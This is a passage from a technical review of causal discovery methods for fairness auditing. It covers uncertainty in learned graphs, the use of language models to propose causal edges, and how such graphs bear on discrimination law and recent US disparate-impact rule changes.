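In the simulations above, Zuo and colleagues took the equivalence class from the true graph. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*, ran similar simulations but used PC to learn the equivalence class from 1,000 records. With 10 variables, the strict predictor's unfairness was 0.128, compared with 0.195 for a predictor using all the variables. The strict predictor is guaranteed to have zero unfairness when the equivalence class is correct, but here it reduced unfairness by only about a third because many of the supposed non-descendants were in fact descendants.

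Li and colleagues' tests on real data show the same problem. They split the COMPAS data into 100 batches of only about 60 people each and learned a graph from each batch. The strict predictor reduced unfairness from 0.273 to 0.238. On the Adult data, with nearly 500 people per batch, unfairness fell from 0.506 to 0.187, but the error rose by 41%.

### Keeping every variable and limiting the effect

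Instead of discarding descendants, one can use every variable and penalise the predictor for depending on the attribute. In their 2024 study, Zuo and colleagues do this for interventional fairness, which requires the distribution of predictions to be the same under do(a₁) and do(a₀), with any explaining variables held fixed. It is a weaker requirement than counterfactual fairness, because it concerns groups and not individuals. The predictor minimises

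prediction error + λ × difference between the two distributions

where a larger λ puts more weight on fairness. The predictor can still use a descendant such as study time, provided that its combined use of all the variables cancels the attribute's influence. In simulations with 5 to 30 variables, some values of λ gave almost the fairness of the strict predictor with almost the accuracy of an unrestricted one.

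The approach is most useful when the attribute influences nearly every other variable. Zuo and colleagues applied it to 32,581 borrowers, comparing predicted defaults at ages 23 and 30. Every other variable in their graph was a descendant of age, so the strict method had no variables left to predict from. The penalised predictor could still reduce the difference in predictions between the two ages, with some loss of accuracy.

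This flexibility depends on a model of how the attribute affects each variable, and if the model is wrong, the influences will not cancel exactly. Zuo and colleagues used normal distributions for convenience. They caution that their test on the student data was small, with 19 simulated records for girls and 20 for boys.

If an undirected edge joins the attribute or an explaining variable to the rest of the graph, the effect is not determined. Zuo and colleagues then average the unfairness over the possible directions. This average can be small even when the unfairness is serious under one graph. For example, a predictor with no unfairness under three of four possible graphs and a gap of 12 points under the other has an average gap of 3 points, which is within Zhang, Wu and Wu's limit.

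Li and colleagues limit the worst case instead. They don't have to examine every graph, because adjusting for the attribute's direct causes is enough to calculate its total effect. In the marriage and loan example, the six equivalent graphs give only four possible sets of direct causes for marriage:

| Direct causes of marriage | Graphs | Total effect of marriage on the loan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.26 |
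| Employment | 1 | 0.10 |
| Loan | 1 | 0 |
| Employment and loan | 2 | 0 |

Maathuis and colleagues introduced this shortcut, called IDA, in 2009. Li and colleagues use it to estimate each possible effect of the attribute on the predictions, then penalise the largest.

The worst case on the list is not always the true worst case, because the list can omit the correct adjustment set. With graphs learned from 1,000 simulated records, the method found the correct adjustment sets with a precision of 44% and a recall of 27%. Giving it half of the true arrows as background knowledge raised these figures to 74% and 40%, but the correct set was still often missing. *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning* also found that background knowledge made learned graphs more accurate in fairness settings.

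In the simulations, Li and colleagues' predictor was fairer but less accurate than one using every variable. With 10 variables, its error was 0.623, compared with 0.576. Li and colleagues report that it was both fairer and more accurate on the real datasets. On Adult, the error fell from 0.433 to 0.375 and unfairness from 0.506 to 0.171. The gain in accuracy is suspicious because a penalty cannot make the same type of model fit its training data better. The two predictors probably differed in other ways, or the unrestricted one was overfitted. The unfairness figures are also partly simulated, because the researchers needed a true graph to compare with and picked one at random from those that the data allowed.

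These methods may add little for race and sex. Li and colleagues note that neither attribute has causes in the usual datasets. If there are also no hidden common causes and no explaining variables to hold fixed, the total effect of race on a prediction is the difference between the groups' predictions, as it was for gender at Berkeley. One can measure and limit that difference without a graph. Causal direction matters more for an attribute such as disability, which can have causes in the data. Li and colleagues studied disability in 32,593 Open University records, and their method reduced unfairness from 0.088 to 0.024. The strict predictor did nearly as well, at 0.029, with almost no loss of accuracy.

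*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) applies the worst-case idea to a coarser graph. The analyst first groups related variables into clusters, such as medical results or physical test scores, and the algorithm learns only the arrows between clusters. This takes far fewer independence tests, which reduces the risk of errors.

Arrows into the same cluster may point to different variables within it. If sex affects one physical test and education affects another, the cluster of physical tests looks like a collider between sex and education, but no single test depends on both. Holding the test scores fixed therefore creates no association between sex and education. Chikahara's method records such exceptions alongside the arrows. The analyst must also choose clusters that do not influence each other in a cycle. For example, if education affects income and income affects later training,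 education and training cannot share a cluster that excludes income.

### Bounds for individuals

A protected attribute can still affect an individual's prediction even when its effect on groups is limited. *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds on what a particular person's prediction would have been with a different value of the attribute.

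If the attribute had been different, some of the person's other characteristics might have been different too. Take a married applicant with a job. If employment influences marriage, the right comparison is an unmarried applicant with the same job, but if marriage influences employment, the unmarried version of this applicant might not have the job. Su and colleagues prove that one can calculate the prediction exactly if the characteristics used to describe the person include no descendants or possible descendants of the attribute. Otherwise, they consider every combination of possible descendants and take the lowest and highest predictions. Three possible descendants give eight combinations, which is usually far fewer than the number of graphs. They then adjust the predictor to limit the worst case.

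These bounds allow for arrows whose direction is unknown, but not for arrows that the algorithm got wrong. Su and colleagues illustrate how reversing one arrow can make a descendant of the attribute look like a non-descendant. Their method examines only the part of the graph around the attribute, partly to avoid errors elsewhere.

### Resampling the graph

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, also allow for errors that arise because a different sample would have produced a different graph. Their audit works as follows:

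1. Draw many resamples of the records and run a score-based discovery algorithm on each.
2. List every graph in each resulting equivalence class.
3. For each graph, fit a linear model and use it to calculate what each person's record would have been with the other value of the attribute.
4. Give these altered records to the classifier under audit, and count how many of its predictions change.
5. Report the average share of changed predictions, and its range across the graphs.

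One audit examined three classifiers that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data without using race. With no background knowledge, 100 resamples produced 57 equivalence classes and 1,061 graphs. Putting race, age and sex in the first tier, with no arrows between them, reduced these to 29 classes and 352 graphs. The graphs were then more alike overall, but differed more in the part that descends from race.

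The estimated bias was large. Among white defendants whom the classifiers predicted would not reoffend, changing their race to Black reversed the prediction for the following shares:

| Classifier | Average | 95% range across graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% | 41.7% to 42.3% |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% | 28.8% to 28.8% |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% | 24.5% to 29.1% |

These intervals can have zero width because they cover variation between graphs but not the uncertainty from the limited size of the test set. With roughly 490 white defendants in the test set, a share of 28.8% has a standard error of at least 2 percentage points from sampling alone.

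A bigger concern is that all 352 graphs share the same assumptions. Valério and colleagues put race in the first tier and allowed no hidden causes, so any edge between race and prior offences must point from race to prior offences. Rho and colleagues allowed hidden causes and concluded that race had no effect on the criminal record. The narrow ranges reported by Valério and colleagues show that their conclusion hardly depends on the arrows that differ between the graphs, but these ranges can't resolve the disagreement with Rho and colleagues.

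A simulation in the same paper shows how much the constraints matter. It has an attribute and two other variables, and these are the results for logistic regression:

| Background knowledge | Average share of predictions changed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
| Attribute comes first | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
| No arrow from the attribute to X₁ | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |

The last two ranges are both fairly narrow, but they do not overlap, so at least one must be wrong. An analyst who forbids the wrong arrow can therefore get a precise but mistaken verdict.

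The average of 0.205 with no background knowledge is also misleading. The number of graphs implies that 91 of the 100 resamples produced an undirected chain, which is consistent with three graphs. If the attribute influences the other variables in only one of the three, about a third of the graphs would give a share near 0.58 and most of the rest would give zero, so the average would not describe either group.

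Bayesian model averaging, which weights each graph by its probability given the data, can have the same problem. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) divides the variance of an averaged effect into the uncertainty within each graph and the variation between graphs, and warns that reporting a single graph omits the variation between them. In the loan example, if the graphs with effects of 0.26 and 0.10 are equally probable, the average is 0.18, which is wrong under both. With 1,000 people, the standard error within each graph is about 0.03 and the standard deviation between graphs is 0.08, so the choice of graph accounts for about 87% of the variance. Ten times as many people would reduce the standard error to about 0.01 but leave the 0.08 unchanged. Reporting both effects and the arrow on which the graphs differ is more informative than reporting the average.

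### What each approach gives up

| Approach | Question it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| LD3 | Does the attribute affect the outcome directly? | Cannot separate indirect from spurious effects |
| Definite non-descendants only | How can a predictor avoid the attribute's influence? | Discards useful variables, sometimes all of them |
| Average over graphs | How large is the effect on predictions overall? | Can hide a large effect under one graph |
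| Worst case over graphs | How large could the effect on predictions be? | May sacrifice accuracy to guard against a false graph |
| Bounds for individuals | How much could one person's prediction change? | May be too wide to give a verdict |
| Resampled graphs | Would another sample change the verdict? | Ranges depend heavily on the constraints |

All of these methods except LD3 assume there are no hidden common causes. LD3 allows some, but it requires every direct cause of the outcome to be recorded. Considering more graphs does not help if they all leave out the same variable. An auditor who suspects a particular hidden cause, such as neighbourhood in the COMPAS data, would learn more from the sensitivity analyses described earlier, or from obtaining data on that variable and rerunning the analysis.

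## Language models as a source of causal edges

The algorithms described so far ignore column names. PC would find the same edges in the COMPAS data if the columns were named V1 to V5. That is why it could leave open whether a defendant's race influences their age, which anyone reading the names would rule out. Large language models have learned about cause and effect from vast amounts of text, so researchers have started asking them for causal edges between variables.

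*LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2026) compared three language models with three discovery algorithms, including PC, on 26 published networks from fields such as medicine and ecology. The language models received disguised variable names, with descriptions in half of the requests, while the algorithms received 10,000 simulated records. The language models found 60% of the true edges and directed 96% of those correctly, while the algorithms found 80% and directed 77% of those correctly. Each source therefore found and correctly directed roughly 60% of all the true edges, but they made different mistakes. Averaging the two gave a more accurate graph than the better source alone in 22 of the 26 networks.

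Language models' advantage in determining edge direction may be smaller in fairness work, because the analyst can usually supply the easy directions as tiers. For the remaining pairs, such as education and marital status, a language model may have no better basis than a human expert for choosing a direction. The 26 reference graphs came from experts and literature reviews, so a model trained on the same literature would tend to reproduce them.

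### Three ways of asking

Pairwise questioning means asking the model, for each pair of variables, whether one causes the other. With 15 variables, there are 105 pairs. Breadth-first questioning means first asking which variables have no causes in the list, then asking what each of those directly causes, and repeating this for each newly named variable. It needs at most one more request than there are variables, but later questions build on earlier answers, so an early mistake can lead to others. Whole-graph questioning means asking for all the edges at once.

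Language models tend to propose too many edges. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, put about 2.5 million pairwise questions to 12 openly available models, using six published graphs. Each question asked whether A directly causes B. The table covers pairs for which the published graph has no such arrow:

| Relation in the published graph | Wrongly answered "yes" |
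|---|---|
| A influences B only through other variables | 40.0% |
| B directly causes A | 36.0% |
| Any other pair without an arrow from A to B | 28.2% |

The errors in the first row are the most worrying for fairness. If sex influences pay only through occupation, a wrong "yes" makes indirect discrimination look direct. The models' stated confidence was little help in spotting these errors, since it was at least 80% for about 81% of the false answers in that row. Keeping only the edges that appeared under at least four of five differently worded prompts made the larger models' graphs 45% less dense, but raised the share of correct edges only from 25% to 33%.

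A language model asked for a whole causal graph can still draw direct edges between variables that are linked only indirectly or by a common cause. In Kitson and Constantinou's study, 31% of the false edges joined variables with only an indirect effect between them, and 30% joined variables with a common cause.

### A benchmark modelled on the Adult dataset

Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, which was published at the AAAI conference in 2026, combined a language model with data to look for paths from protected attributes. Their method extends breadth-first questioning by giving each pair of variables a score and asking about the highest-scoring pair first:

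S = w₁ × (MI + PCorr)/2 + w₂ × confidence + w₃ × 1.5/(1 + times asked)

MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. PCorr is their partial correlation. The confidence term reflects the model's confidence in its previous answer about the pair, and the last term makes repeated questions less likely. If the model's answer is that the first variable causes the second, the method adds an arrow from the first to the second, unless that arrow would create a cycle.

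As Zanna and Sano define it, the method chooses only among variable pairs it has not yet queried the language model about. These pairs have no previous answer and a query count of zero, so the last two terms should be the same for all of them. In that case, the data determine only the order of the queries, and the language model's answers alone determine whether an edge exists.

Nobody knows the true graph of the Adult data, so Zanna and Sano simulated data with the same 15 columns. They chose 28 arrows based on earlier fairness research, including direct arrows from sex and race to income, but not from age to income. A hidden variable representing social advantage influences education, capital gains, working hours and income. They also added random errors, such as changing 5% of the entries in categorical columns.

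The results below are averages over four simulated datasets. F1 combines the share of proposed edges that are true with the share of true edges the method found, and equals 1 only if both shares are 100%.

| Method | Edges proposed | F1 | Direct edges to income from sex, race or age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanna and Sano's method | 17 | 0.585 | Sex and race |
| GES | 44 | 0.473 | None |
| Pairwise questions | 69 | 0.470 | All three |
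| Breadth-first questions | 64 | 0.456 | All three |
| PC | 33 | 0.382 | None |
| DAGMA | 50 | 0.180 | None |
| NOTEARS | 27 | 0.039 | None |

Only their method found both true direct edges without the false one from age. Its F1 is probably higher than an auditor would get, because they ran 200 trials per dataset with different settings and chose the settings by F1 against the true graph, which an auditor wouldn't have.

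The method also found only about 3 of the 25 indirect paths from the protected attributes to income. Indirect paths carry 87% of the total effect in the true graph, but only 32% in the graph that the method recovered. An auditor relying on it would therefore conclude that most of the effect was direct, when most of it was indirect. (The absolute sizes are hard to interpret, since the true total effect is given as 4.89 although income can only be 0 or 1.)

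A more basic problem with the benchmark is that its graph does not match its data. The graph has 12 arrows into income, but the formula that generates income uses only five of those variables: sex, race, capital gains, years of education and working hours. An algorithm that learned the formula perfectly would be penalized for leaving out the arrows from the other seven, which include marital status and occupation.

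Even the arrows from sex and race to income are hard to find in the simulated records. A high income requires large capital gains, which almost nobody has outside one occupation, and the simulation's rules admit only white men to that occupation. Once occupation is known, sex and race therefore add almost nothing to a prediction of income, apart from the effect of the recording errors. It is unsurprising that PC and GES missed both arrows. The language model could supply them by drawing on common beliefs about sex, race and income.

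The missing edge from age to income has a similar explanation. Age barely affects income in the simulation, so the pair would score low, and because the method was limited to 100 of the 210 possible queries, it may never have included that pair. The two methods that relied on the language model alone did include the edge, which is sensible for the real world, where pay often rises with age.

So the benchmark is good evidence that a language model can reproduce the arrows fairness researchers expect, but little evidence that it can detect discrimination in a particular dataset. A useful control would simulate incomes that don't depend directly on sex or race, keep the column names, and check whether the method still draws arrows from sex and race to income. In the real Adult data, where the algorithms disagree about the arrow from sex to income, a language model that always answered "yes"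 would settle the disagreement without adding any evidence from the records.

### One path from sex in an Alzheimer's graph

Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, tested whether a more accurate graph leads to a more accurate verdict. Their whole-graph method makes three requests and uses no data:

1. Ask the model for three complete graphs, given the variables' names and descriptions.
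2. Score the graphs with a fixed formula that rewards a moderate number of edges and no cycles, and keep the best two.
3. Ask the model to merge these two, and discard any edge that appears in neither.
4. Ask the model to revise the result by deleting weakly justified edges and adding missing ones.
5. Remove any remaining cycles, giving priority to edges that appeared in more of the original graphs.

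In one experiment, Nagesh and colleagues used a graph of Alzheimer's disease drawn by medical experts, with 11 variables and 19 edges. In that graph, sex influences cognitive test scores along a single path, sex → brain volume → test score. On 100 simulated records, the estimated effect is −0.572, with a 95% interval from −0.695 to −0.440. They ran each method five times, estimated the effect of sex on each resulting graph, and counted a result as wrong unless it showed a clear negative effect.

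| Way of asking | Mean F1 | Mean number of wrong edges | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.586 | 17.8 | 4 of 5 |
| Breadth-first | 0.653 | 13.0 | 3 of 5 |
| Whole-graph | 0.691 | 9.4 | 5 of 5 |

The whole-graph method had the best average structure and the worst record on the verdict, and 12 of the 15 runs were wrong overall. (Its lead in F1 over breadth-first questioning could be due to chance, but it clearly made fewer edge errors.)

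Sex affects the test score through only one path, so one missing edge on that path is enough to remove the total effect. In a linear system, the effect along a path is the product of the strengths of its arrows, and removing one arrow makes that product zero. A graph with the other 18 edges correct and no false ones would show no effect of sex, but would still have an F1 of 0.97.

In four of the five whole-graph runs, the final graph had no arrows from sex. Each of the 15 initial graphs had at least one, but only one graph had the arrow from sex to brain volume. Merging removed all the arrows from sex in one run, and the revision step deleted those left after merging in three others. The revision step improved F1 on average, so a developer judging the method by F1 would have kept that step. Nagesh and colleagues suggest requiring the model to state a reason before it deletes an arrow from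 a protected attribute. An auditor could also treat a zero effect as unresolved if the graph has no directed path from the protected attribute to the outcome.

Pairwise questioning failed in a different way, by adding a direct arrow from sex to the test score in four runs. One of those runs gave a clear effect with the wrong sign.

GES, which used the 100 records, got the right verdict with an estimate of −0.843, but for the wrong reasons. Its graph had nine paths from sex to the test score, and their absolute effects added up to about seven times the reference effect. The true path was among them but had the wrong sign, and the total was negative only because the other paths outweighed it.

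This is a single path in simulated data, so it isn't evidence about real sex differences in cognition. The language model was the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and a current model might well propose the arrow from sex to brain volume. But a missing edge would affect the calculation in the same way whichever model omitted it.

### Memorised graphs

A language model can score well on a published graph by having memorized it. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the name of a dataset and its variables, and asked for the edges. It perfectly reproduced Asia, a well-known network of eight variables about lung disease. It did worse on larger networks, with an F1 of 0.44 on one with 20 variables.

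GPT-4 scored zero on the Alzheimer's graph that Nagesh and colleagues later used. This seems odd, because breadth-first questions in the same study reached an F1 of 0.56 on it. Even a model with no memory of the graph should guess some edges from the variable names. Perhaps GPT-4 treated the request as a test of recall and did not guess.

Later audits suggest that memorisation is mostly a problem with small, famous graphs. Kumar and colleagues flagged 5 of their 12 models as possibly familiar with a version of the Asia graph, and none as familiar with the other five graphs. *DMCD* (2026) reports that several probes of the model behind its discovery method found no evidence that the method relied on memorised graphs. Kitson and Constantinou found that combining language models with data helped about as much on networks that were easy to recognise as on others. However, another language model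 had written their disguised variable descriptions after seeing the true networks, so the descriptions may still have contained some hints.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) avoids known graphs altogether by building random new ones from individual cause-and-effect statements collected from the web. A model may still have been trained on each statement, but it cannot have been trained on the whole graph.

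For fairness, a language model's memorizing of individual causal statements matters more than its memorizing of whole graphs. In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) studied two models whose training text is public. The text for one of them contained "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and the reverse claim 99 times. The models were more accurate about causal relations that their training text stated more often, and less confident about true relations that it often stated backwards. The researchers then trained one model on invented relations between made-up words, and its accuracy rose with the number of repetitions.

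In that experiment, repetition was enough to teach a relation that has no basis in reality. Stereotypes are also widely repeated, so a language model could learn them the same way. Several models trained on similar text would then reproduce the same stereotypes, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

### Stereotypes

*BiasCause* (Xie, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on stereotypes. It asked four models from 2024 questions about social groups, such as who is more likely to be the main carer for elderly parents, and had them draw the causal graph behind each answer. An answer to such a question was correct if it left the question undecided or didn't name a social group without adding enough context. The best model answered correctly 13.8% of the time, and nearly all the wrong answers came with a graph that led from a protected attribute to the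 outcome. When the models had to recommend a job for a person from their name alone, they often inferred the person's gender or race and used it in the recommendation.

Xie and colleagues designed the questions to provoke biased answers, so 13.8% does not measure how often models are biased in ordinary use. Their definition of bias is also very broad, since it counts any path from a protected attribute to an outcome for which groups ought to be treated fairly, such as access to education. Zanna and Sano's true graph has an arrow from sex to education, so the same arrow could count as correct in their study and as biased in Xie and colleagues' study.

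The two studies have different requirements for a graph. A graph for an audit should include an arrow from sex to education if sex influences education, however unjust that influence is. Training a model to avoid such arrows could make it worse at describing discrimination. Such training might be why the revision step in Nagesh and colleagues' method deleted the arrows from sex, but the instruction to remove weakly justified edges could explain the deletions just as well. They did not test which was responsible.

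Combining a language model with data does not necessarily correct a stereotype. In Srivastava and colleagues' combined method, PC cannot remove an edge that the language model proposed, even if the two variables test as independent. The method raised PC's F1 on the Alzheimer's graph from 0.51 to 0.66. But if the language model proposed an edge between gender and admission at Berkeley based on a stereotype of gender discrimination, that edge would stay in the graph at any test threshold.

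Kitson and Constantinou give the language models and the algorithms equal weight and keep an edge if its average support is at least 30%. An edge that the language models rate at 60% can therefore enter the graph even if no algorithm finds it. An audit would be safer if it used the language models only to direct edges that the data support, since they did best at direction in these tests, and if it recorded which directions came from them.

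### Tests with newer models

Tests published in late 2026 include stronger models, but they don't settle the question for protected attributes. *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (Patel, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on Asia, the network that earlier models had memorised, so this result could reflect memory, reasoning or both. Weaker models depended heavily on the descriptions they were given. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.29 on a version of F1 when given only the variable names, and 0.84 when the descriptions revealed part of the graph.

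*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from five vendors on finding the direct causes of an outcome by running simulated experiments within a budget. The variables had random names so that the models could not answer from memory. In the linear version of the task, 94% of the errors that the researchers could trace came from poorly designed experiments rather than misread results. One mid-range model found the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when given data from properly controlled experiments, but in only 9 when the same amount of data measured total instead of direct effects.

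The models therefore had trouble mostly with choosing a comparison that isolates a direct effect. An auditor working from existing records faces the same problem and cannot solve it by running experiments on race or sex.

Language models can also supply a coarser graph, which takes fewer judgements. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) uses one to sort variables into possible confounders and mediators. For the Adult dataset, this takes one judgement for each of the 13 variables other than the protected attribute and the outcome, instead of one for each of 105 pairs. But each judgement matters more. In the earlier loan example, calling employment a confounder instead of a mediator cut the total effect of marriage from 0.26 to 0.10.

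## Discovered graphs as evidence in audits and in law

A causal graph with edges drawn by an algorithm, an expert or a language model may be used as evidence in a dispute over whether an employer or a lender broke the law. Discrimination law also involves causal questions, but its categories do not correspond exactly to direct and indirect effects.

### What the law asks

US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that is neutral on its face but harms one group more than others, without a sufficient business reason. *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the case about the high-school diploma, established disparate impact claims, and Congress wrote them into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

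EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Its 2000 directive on racial equality defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

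The usual test of causation is the "but-for" test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different without the attribute. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court described it as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. (Title VII also allows a claim if the attribute was only a "motivating factor", though the remedies are limited if the employer would have made the same decision anyway.)

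| Legal notion | Closest causal quantity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | Direct effect | Requires a motive, which a graph does not show |
| Direct discrimination (EU) | Direct effect | Includes some effects that run through a mediator |
| Disparate impact (US) | Effect along the path through one practice | Concerns a change in the practice, not in the attribute |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | Indirect effect | Can include associations that the attribute did not cause |

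### Direct edges and direct discrimination

A direct edge means only that the influence does not pass through the measured mediators. Suppose an employer pays extra for night work, more men than women work nights, and the records omit shifts. With enough data, a discovery algorithm would draw sex → pay, even though the payroll formula never used sex. If the records included shifts, that edge would disappear, and a court would treat the night premium as a neutral practice. Omitting a mediator from the records can therefore make a possible case of disparate impact look like disparate treatment.

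Binkyte and colleagues write that an effect along the direct path is always discriminatory and can never be justified. This claim is too strong for a graph with missing mediators, and also too strong as a statement of law, since both US and EU law allow a few jobs to require a particular sex or religion.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since an employer can refuse only women for that reason. In a graph with a column for pregnancy, the path is sex → pregnancy → hiring, and the direct effect of sex is zero. To match the ruling, an analyst would have to label pregnancy a proxy.

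### Indirect effects and neutral practices

A disparate-impact claim concerns the effect of a practice, which differs from the indirect effect of a protected attribute. Suppose 80% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants have a diploma, and an employer hires half of the diploma holders in each group and nobody else. The hiring rates are then 40% and 25%, and the indirect effect of race through the diploma is the whole 15-point gap.

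How much of the gap the requirement causes depends on what the employer would do without it. If it would also hire half of the applicants without diplomas, the gap would vanish, so the requirement causes all 15 points. If it would hire only a fifth of them, the rates would be 44% and 35%, leaving a gap of 9 points, so the requirement causes 6. The employer's records would be the same in both cases, because it never hired anyone without a diploma. The requirement also applies to every applicant, which makes it a constant in the data, so no algorithm can draw an edge from it. Records from before the requirement, or from a branch that did not use it, would be more useful than a better algorithm.

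Separating indirect from spurious effects may also matter less in court than in the research literature. In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a promotion test that older and ethnic-minority civil servants passed less often, for reasons nobody could identify. The court held that the claimants had to show that the test disadvantaged their group, but not why. On that reasoning, an employer would have to justify such a test even if the gap came from a confounder such as parental wealth.

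### From a group to one applicant

Even a correct graph and a precise estimate of the effect may not settle an individual's claim. Suppose that a lender approves 42 of 100 minority applicants, and would have approved 50 of them if it had treated them as members of the majority. At most 42 of those 50 are among the people it did approve, so at least 8 of the 58 rejected applicants were denied a loan because of their group. The number could be as high as 50 if the lender would have rejected all 42 approved applicants had it treated them as members of the majority. For any one rejected applicant, the probability that group membership made the difference is therefore between 14% and 86%.

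If the lender never favours a minority applicant, the probability is exactly 14%. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely than not, so each applicant could fail on this evidence alone even though the lender wronged 8 of them. A regulator looking at the lender's overall conduct could act on those 8 cases without knowing who the applicants were.

### The case for causal evidence

Binkyte and colleagues argue that liability depends on a counterfactual, while most fairness measures only compare rates. In their simulated hiring data, an employer hires 28.9% of liberals and 37.3% of conservatives, yet the total effect of being liberal is +2.7 percentage points. This total combines a direct effect of −11.7 points with positive effects through community service and place of residence. The raw gap in hiring rates therefore has the opposite sign to the total effect and does not isolate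 the direct penalty.

(The simulation has a flaw as printed. Its formulas draw political belief and socioeconomic status independently, which leaves no confounding, so the raw gap should match the total effect except for chance. The code may differ from the formulas.)

Second, they argue that a causal audit does not need access to an algorithm's code. Their comparison with past human decisions, described earlier, classifies an algorithm by whether it matches, amplifies, reduces, reverses, removes or introduces the attribute's total effect. In the simulation, an algorithm that relied mainly on place of residence reversed the effect of being liberal, from +2.7 points to −8.4, although it did not use political belief. Another algorithm, which they describe as fairer, amplified the effect from +2.7 to +8.1. The categories are easy to explain to a judge, but they do not determine whether an algorithm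 is lawful.

Access to code is an obstacle. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey case about DNA-matching software, the evidence was that a full review of the code would take about eight and a half years. The appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence access to the source code under a protective order. Binkyte and colleagues say that the court relied on general expert opinion about the software instead, but their description better fits *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score although the defendant could not examine how the software calculated it.

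Courts already rely on causal assumptions without noticing them, which is probably the best argument for causal evidence. An expert who compares men's and women's pay within job grades assumes that discrimination did not affect who reached each grade. If it did, the comparison leaves out part of discrimination's effect on pay. A graph makes this assumption explicit, so the other side can challenge it.

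But this argument supports drawing a graph and defending it much more than it supports learning one from the records. None of the court cases that Binkyte and colleagues describe involved a discovered graph, and their demonstration uses simulated data. Researchers, rather than regulators or courts, also did the analyses of COMPAS and the liver waiting list described earlier.

### What standard a learned graph should meet

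Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that learned graphs can be unstable and note that courts want evidence that non-specialists can understand and independent experts can verify.

Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), US federal judges consider whether a method is testable, has passed peer review, has a known error rate, is governed by standards, and is generally accepted by experts. The PC algorithm has passed peer review and has long been used in statistics. Its error rate on social data is unknown, because nobody has the true graphs to compare its output with. There is also no agreed standard for choosing the threshold, the tiers or the coding of variables.

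An opposing expert could easily challenge an edge in a discovered graph, since a different threshold can remove it, as it did in the Berkeley data. With two algorithms, three thresholds and three ways of coding the variables, each side has 18 analyses to choose from and needs only one that supports its case. A neutral expert could reduce the problem by fixing these choices before anyone analyses the outcome and reporting every result.

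How strict the standard should be depends on what the graph is for:

| Use | What the graph should survive |
|---|---|
| Deciding where to investigate | A check for impossible arrows |
| Challenging the other side's graph | A test of one specific independence, with an estimate of how far it fails |
| Supporting a finding of liability | Every plausible graph, threshold and coding, and a sensitivity analysis for hidden causes |
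| Clearing a decision-maker | Proof that the data could have revealed an effect large enough to matter |

The second use is the most promising for litigation. Suppose an employer says that sex affects pay only through job grade. Then sex and pay should be independent within each grade, apart from confounding or errors in the records. If they are clearly dependent, the employer's account is incomplete, and showing this doesn't require trusting an algorithm to direct any arrows. Apparent independence is much weaker evidence for the account, especially with few employees. The last use is the most demanding because a missing edge may only mean that there were too few records, as the power calculations for PC showed.

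### US rules since April 2025

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed US agencies to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and to give its enforcement low priority (the law firm McGuireWoods, 2025). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules for recipients of federal funds (*Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations*, 2025). A change to the federal credit rules removed the equivalent "effects test", effective 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The Education Department and the Federal Trade Commission made similar changes that summer (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026; Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

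Some claims remain available despite these changes. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws are unaffected. Private employment claims under Title VII also remain.

The document that bears most directly on causal evidence is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June. It guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. It describes the three steps of a disparate-impact case:

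1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff shows that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The opinion makes the second step easier for employers and the other two steps harder for plaintiffs. On causation, it requires plaintiffs to show that the practice itself, "not external factors or other employer practices", caused the disparity.

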